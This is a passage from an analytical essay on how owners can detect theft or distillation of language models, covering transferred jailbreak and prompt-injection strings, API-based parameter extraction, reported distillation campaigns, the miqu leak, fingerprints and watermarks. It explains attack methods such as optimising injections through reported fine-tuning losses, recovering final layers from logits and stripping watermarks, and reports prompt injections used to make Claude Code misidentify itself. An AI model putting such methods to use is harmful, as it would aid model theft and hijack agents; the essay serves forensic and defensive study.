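If a transferred string works 2% of the time, these two rates would give likelihood ratios of about 38 and 2.5. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a first-time success would raise the probability of theft to 3.7% in the first case and 0.25% in the second. The comparison is rough because it combines jailbreaks with prompt injections, and nobody has directly tested first-time success as a sign of theft. It does suggest that a first-time success is weaker evidence of theft when the model also resists white-box attacks.

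The investigator should also check whether the string had any effect. In tests by Luo and Han, plain requests succeeded more often than GCG prompts on Claude Sonnet 4. Because answers vary, the investigator could resend the request several times without the string to see whether the model might have complied anyway.

As with images, "first attempt" has to mean the first across all accounts and providers.

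### Failure on the provider's other versions

Neo detected attacks on a leaked image classifier partly because they fitted the leaked version better than the next one. Language models also differ between versions, but the available tests do not separate stolen parameters from other reasons an attack might fit one version better.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks evolved by search against one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on that generation and 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. Gemma 4 was the most resistant to attacks evolved against each earlier generation, so an attack may fail on it only because the newer model is safer.

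The gap can also vary with the product around the model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) covers attacks planted in an AI agent's long-term memory. When prompts optimised for GPT-5-mini were used on GPT-5, their success rate fell from 85% to 0% with one memory system, but only from 80% to 70% with another.

Du and colleagues report a larger drop, with strings optimised on an open model never working on the version with planted traps. But the researchers had trained that version to resist such strings, so the result is little evidence of how ordinary updates affect them.

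A string that works on one version of a model but fails on the versions just before and after it would suggest that the attacker worked on that version. That could help to date a leak, if there was one, but it would not show whether the attacker used the parameters or the API.

### What an API can give away

An attacker who can read a closed model's loss can run much of the GCG search without its parameters. An API that returns token probabilities provides most of the information needed. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes attacks that build a string by querying the target model, sometimes using a local model to reduce the number of queries. The string can be as odd and as closely fitted to the target as one made with stolen parameters.

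Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples and report the training loss. *Fun-tuning* (2025) shows that an attacker could use the losses reported for Google's Gemini models in place of the model's own loss when searching for prompt injections. An investigator looking for earlier trials therefore has to check fine-tuning jobs as well as ordinary prompts.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went further and recovered actual parameters through an API. A language model first turns the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. Its final layer multiplies them by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

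$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Since $h$ is much smaller than $l$, the logits cannot vary freely. Collect them for more than $h$ prompts, and every new set is a combination of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent directions stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding these directions, then gives the final layer in the form

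$$\tilde{W} = W G$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list by using the bias to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, then correcting for it.

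With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for about \$4 and \$12. After aligning the recovered weights with the real ones, they measured an error of at most $7 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-2}$ for random weights. They also found the width of two GPT-3.5 models and estimated that recovering the full final layer would cost \$2,000 for one and \$8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence is to stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities together, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

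The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. An attacker who has only the final layer still cannot compute how the loss changes with the prompt, because that calculation passes through all the other layers. Having the final layer is therefore grey-box access.

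Because of this result, knowing a closed model's width or producing its final layer up to an unknown $G$ no longer proves a leak, since someone who can do either may only have queried the API. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other parts that researchers have recovered, including the decoding algorithm, which picks each token from the probabilities.

Producing $W$ itself would be much stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone cannot determine it exactly in a transformer with the usual residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They mention a possible exception when weights are stored in a coarse 4-bit or 8-bit form, as they often are. Only one choice of $G$ might fit that grid, but finding it is a hard problem in general. An owner shown an exact copy of the final layer should therefore suspect that somebody had the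 weight file.

### Which explanations survive together

A close fit to one version of a model and failure on its other versions are largely the same signal, since both mean that the attacker optimised the string on that version. They should therefore count as one piece of evidence. First-attempt success is separate evidence, because an attacker who optimised the string through the API must have sent earlier queries.

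Suppose a string works nearly every time on one version of a closed model and on no public model, and complete logs show no trials, no unusual requests for token probabilities and no suspicious fine-tuning jobs. It is then unlikely that the attacker used a public surrogate or a query-based attack. That leaves a thief, an employee or business partner with legitimate access to the parameters, or somebody with a good private surrogate.

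That surrogate could be a model distilled from the closed model's answers, and this may not be visible in the logs. None of these studies measured how well strings optimised on such a copy transfer to the original. The provider is in the best position to measure this, because it can optimise strings on its own model, on the best open models and on a distilled copy, then run all of them on each version of its model. That would also give false-alarm rates for the last three signals, which currently have none.

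## How model thefts have come to light in practice

In 2026, US companies and government agencies repeatedly accused Chinese competitors of distilling closed models on a large scale. Their published evidence comes mostly from account records, such as who paid for an account and what its user asked. The leak of a Mistral model came to light in January 2024 simply because somebody posted the file online.

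### The distillation campaigns

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax used prompt injections to try to get Claude Code to treat itself as a MiniMax product.

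Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, though the period they give would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI publishes, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it. These errors are a reason to check the main accusation against more specific evidence, though they don't refute it.

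Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
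| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The operators wanted the reasoning that the models produce before they answer, which OpenAI hides from users. They did not break its encryption or get into a database. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, in Tom's Hardware, reports about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. Some of these requests may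 have failed.

OpenAI attributed a core group of the activity to people linked to Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic's February account does specify the kinds of records the company used, but outsiders cannot check those either.

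### What usage records can show

Distillation uses only black-box access, so the model's owner has a record of every question and answer. The owner would not have this record if somebody copied the parameter file.

Distillation queries look different from the near-duplicate queries that Blacklight searches for. A distiller wants varied training data, so successive questions may share little text, but the type of task and the wording of the instructions repeat. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

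Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the advisory's indicators. All of them have plausible innocent explanations.

| Indicator | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, without idle periods | A program is sending the requests | A customer's scheduled jobs or AI agents |
| Unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | Somebody is running bulk work through flat-rate subscriptions because the API charges by the token | A programmer who uses a subscription heavily through a coding tool |
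| A new subscription that quickly reaches its limit | Somebody bought the account for a job that was already waiting | A firm that has just switched from another provider |
| Coordinated behaviour across many accounts | One operator controls them | A reseller, or a company with many employees |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | The operator is switching routes to avoid detection | New software, or a change of network |

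SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies saw accounts with similar registration and payment details, and from thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. It warns that behavioural rules can confuse distillation with benchmarking or with a large customer's legitimate work.

Looking at one account at a time is not enough. Anthropic's February totals come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, well within what a busy subscriber might send. Tom's Hardware describes a later case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, in which Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. It spread them over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so each account sent only five to six requests per day. Any per-account limit low enough to catch that would also block ordinary customers. The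 early stateful detector that kept a separate history for each account had the same weakness.

The companies often buy access from commercial proxy services, which the agencies call "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. An investigator may therefore be able to identify the reseller from shared payment details and coordinated timing, but not which of its customers sent a given question. The investigator needs other evidence to name a particular lab, such as the metadata that matched Moonshot's staff.

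Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% and says that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. If exactly 0.1% of innocent accounts were flagged, and 1 account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, even a system that caught every distiller would flag about one innocent account for each guilty one. Metadata that names a researcher at a rival lab would then matter more than the initial flag.

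The reduction is also only in the distillation that Anthropic can detect. The measured amount would fall whether distillers gave up or switched to a route that its classifiers miss.

### What the accused deny

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory a day later. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also said US developers had distilled Chinese models extensively and accused Washington of a double standard.

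DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In July, however, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

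The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common, but that doesn't show whether a company opened fraudulent accounts to do it. The ministry is right, though, that the practice isn't confined to China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

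The agencies make a weaker claim about the Chinese government than about the companies. They write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence for it.

Resemblance between two models is also weak evidence of theft. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's output to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report rests largely on unnamed sources, and that similar answers do not establish that one company trained on another's. OpenChat 3.5, for example, identified itself as GPT-4, but it may have learned to do so either from GPT-4 directly or from a public collection of GPT-4's answers posted by someone else.

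### Distilled copies as surrogates

The accusers worry mainly about lost capabilities and missing safeguards, but attackers can also use a distilled copy as a surrogate to develop attacks on the original.

An attacker can use a model that someone else distilled. The parameters of DeepSeek's R1 are public. If the agencies are right that DeepSeek trained it partly on US models' answers, anyone can download a surrogate that learned from those models. The original owner's logs would contain DeepSeek's queries, perhaps from more than a year before the attack, but no distillation queries from the attacker. An investigator who searches the attacker's accounts for signs of distillation would find none and might wrongly rule out a distilled surrogate.

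Attacks might not transfer well from such a copy, because a model that learned from several teachers and much other text may not share any one teacher's weaknesses.

Hiding a model's reasoning may not prevent useful copies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an experiment that trained versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work. One version saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and another saw only what users normally see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first usually did better initially. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. These tests measured skill at cyber tasks, which may not predict how well attacks transfer.

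### The miqu leak

In late January 2024, somebody posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on the message board 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early user tests in which it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, the French company Mistral's strongest open model. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which was available only through an API. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, users speculated that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, or that an employee or customer had.

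Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January. In a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. A quantised model stores each parameter at lower precision to save space.

In his statement, Mensch did not say that the watermark identified the customer. It may have, but Mistral could also have recognised the file in other ways and then asked the few customers who had it.

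The precision of the file is a small clue to who leaked it. In a discussion titled *Might consider attribution* on the model's Hugging Face page, users asked for a full-precision version, and one guessed that the person who posted the model had only the quantised one. If some customers had received the full version and others the quantised one, the file's precision would have suggested that the leaker was in the second group, though anyone with the full version could have quantised it.

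An owner who has a suspect file can also compare its parameters directly with the original's. Here the shared ancestor complicates the comparison, because every model that somebody trained from Llama 2 resembles Llama 2 to some extent. The owner should therefore compare the changes made since then. If $\theta_0$ is Llama 2, $\theta$ the owner's model and $\phi$ the suspect, all written as long lists of parameters, a suitable measure is

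$$\cos(\phi-\theta_0,\; \theta-\theta_0) = \frac{(\phi-\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)}{\lVert\phi-\theta_0\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}$$

An exact copy scores 1. If quantisation adds random rounding errors as large overall as the changes from training, the score falls to about 0.71. Two unrelated sets of changes to 70 billion parameters would typically score within a few millionths of zero. Independent training on similar text probably produces somewhat similar changes, so the owner should also measure the score for other Llama 2 descendants, but a gap as large as the one between 0.71 and nearly zero would leave little doubt. Nothing indicates that Mistral used this test.

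Inferring a theft from an attack works poorly in the miqu case. An employee of a legitimate holder leaked the model, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". Once the file was public, anyone could compute a white-box attack on it. An attack that fitted miqu closely would have shown that the attacker had the file or something derived from it, but not who had leaked it.

In another case involving an insider, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. An unusually well-fitted attack plays no part in the discovery in either that report or the public accounts of miqu. The same is true of the distillation campaigns, where the owners relied on usage records.

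### Testing a copy through its training data

An owner can rarely compare their model's parameters with those of a suspected copy. A rival may offer its model only through an API, and a distilled copy has different parameters anyway. In either case, the owner has to look for behaviour that the suspect model may have inherited from the original.

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, look for traces of the owner's training data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundaries away from the examples it learns from, so the model is slightly more secure in its answers on those examples than on new ones. A stolen copy should inherit this difference, even if the thief distilled it without ever seeing the training set. With only API access, the test works like this:

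1. The owner takes some private training examples and some comparable examples that the model never saw.
2. For each, the owner adds more and more noise until the suspect model changes its answer, and records how much noise that took. The owner repeats this with several kinds of noise.
3. A small model, fitted beforehand on the owner's own classifier, turns these measurements into a score for how much the example looks like training data.
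4. A statistical test checks whether the private examples have a higher average score than the new ones.

The difference is too small to show on one example, but it builds up over many. With $n$ examples in each group, average scores $\bar c_{\text{private}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{new}}$, and a standard deviation $s$ in both groups, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar c_{\text{private}} - \bar c_{\text{new}}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

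Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 10 examples in each group, $t$ is about 1.1, and a model that was not stolen would reach a value at least that high by chance about 14% of the time. With 50 in each group, $t$ is 2.5 and the chance drops below 1%. Maini and colleagues report that on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, owners could claim theft with more than 99% confidence after revealing 50 training examples.

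A positive result means the suspect learned from the owner's data, either directly or through the owner's model. It does not distinguish a copied parameter file from distillation or from a stolen dataset. If the data are public, it does not show theft at all. Most large language models train on overlapping text from the web, so an owner would have to use material that nobody else had.

The 99% figure is also less reliable than it sounds. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that the method can wrongly flag an independent model as stolen if it was trained on non-overlapping data from the same distribution as the owner's. Such a model can have wide margins around the owner's examples without having seen them. They confirmed this experimentally for the version that needs only API access. They also showed that a thief can escape detection by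 training the stolen copy adversarially, at some loss of accuracy. The statistical test assesses only whether the difference between the two groups of examples could be due to chance, so its p-value is not the probability that the suspect model is independent.

### Fingerprints that only copies share

A fingerprint here is a set of inputs on which the owner's model and its copies give the same unusual answers while independent models don't. Making one requires no change to the model, so the owner can do it after deployment.

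Adversarial examples are a natural choice because they provoke unusual answers. However, ordinary ones often transfer to independent models too. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, therefore search for examples that transfer to copies only. They first make a set of surrogates $S$ from the owner's model, for instance by distilling it, and train a set of independent reference models $R$. They then look for inputs $x$ with a high value of

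$$\operatorname{Conf}(x) = \operatorname{Transfer}(S, x)\,\big(1 - \operatorname{Transfer}(R, x)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{Transfer}$ is the share of the models in a set that give the chosen wrong answer. For example, an input that works on 90% of the surrogates and 80% of the reference models scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. If it works on 90% and 10%, it scores 0.81.

The owner tests a suspect model by counting how often it gives the expected wrong answers. In these experiments, every copy scored higher than every independent model. With earlier fingerprints, a randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen independent model only 63% of the time. The new fingerprints still worked after distillation and several other alterations to a copy.

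This success shows that models distilled from the same original can share weaknesses with it that independent models lack. An attacker who has a distilled copy but not the original's parameters might therefore find attacks that work on the original and fail on public models. For language models, that combination looked like evidence that the attacker had optimised a prompt on the closed model itself. However, Lukas and colleagues measured transfer from the original to its copies, and transfer in the other direction could be worse.

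### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that the owner plants in a model in advance. In an image classifier, it is typically a set of odd pictures that the model is trained to label in a particular way. An independently trained model is unlikely to give those labels, but so is a distilled copy if the thief never queried the original with such pictures. To prevent this, *DeepTracer* (2025) ties the watermark closely to the model's main task, so that a thief who copies the useful behaviour should also copy the watermark. Shan and colleagues designed their trapdoors to catch attacks, but the trapdoors also passed to surrogates.

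For language models, the owner can mark the answers instead. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest before each token, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count. If a text has $T$ tokens, $G$ of them are green, and the green part is a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the count exceeds chance by

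$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

standard deviations. A student model that trains on marked answers may pick up a weak preference for green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and 560 of a suspect's 1,000 tokens are, $z$ is about 3.8, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that they could detect such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

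A thief who expects a watermark can remove it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried rewording the watermarked answers before training the student model on them, and also tried counteracting the preference the student inherited from the watermark when it generates text. Targeted rewording and the correction during generation both removed the watermark completely, and the correction did so without losing what the student had learned. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the suspect has the skill and motive to remove one.

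The choice of watermark can also help an owner tell distillation from theft of the model file. A model trained on the original's answers picks up their preference for green tokens, but a pattern hidden in the parameters that doesn't affect the answers appears only in copies of the file. An owner who uses both marks and finds only the first has reason to suspect distillation, unless someone has altered the file enough to destroy the second.

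### Accusations against independent models

All of these tests assume that the accuser is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). A dishonest owner needs inputs that make an independent model behave like a copy of their own. Transferable adversarial examples do this, and the owner can make them without seeing the model they later claim was stolen.

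Suppose a finding of theft requires a suspect model to match at least 70 of 100 fingerprint answers. An honest owner might choose inputs on which independent models match 10. A dishonest owner could choose adversarial examples that transfer 80% of the time, so an innocent suspect would match about 80. Recording the fingerprint and its date with a third party doesn't prevent this, because examples made today can transfer to models trained next year.

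Liu and colleagues applied this idea to watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference. Their false claims, including one against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition, always succeeded against schemes that followed the general procedure they identified. They argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which nobody has managed to do.

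The remedies discussed mainly limit the accuser's choice of evidence. A neutral judge can generate the test inputs or check that the accuser generated them by the prescribed method. Both options require the accuser to give the judge access to the model, and checking the method can take a lot of computation.

The judge can also try the evidence on models that are known to be independent. If many of them match, the evidence is worthless against the suspect too. If none match, the strength of the evidence depends on how many the judge tried. After $m$ independent models without a match, the judge can be 95% confident that the rate of false matches is below the value of $q$ that satisfies

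$$(1-q)^m = 0.05$$

For 20 models this is about 14%, so a match supports copying over independent development by a factor of at least 7, assuming a real copy always matches. For 100 models it is about 3%, and the factor is at least 34. The models must also be realistic alternatives to theft, so in a dispute over a model like miqu, the judge would have to include other descendants of Llama 2.

A judge could train 100 small image classifiers for this purpose, but not 100 large language models. For those, the judge would have to use other companies' models, some of which may also have been trained on answers from the accuser's model. Such a model could match because it is partly a copy, and the judge would then wrongly treat the match as weakening the evidence of theft.
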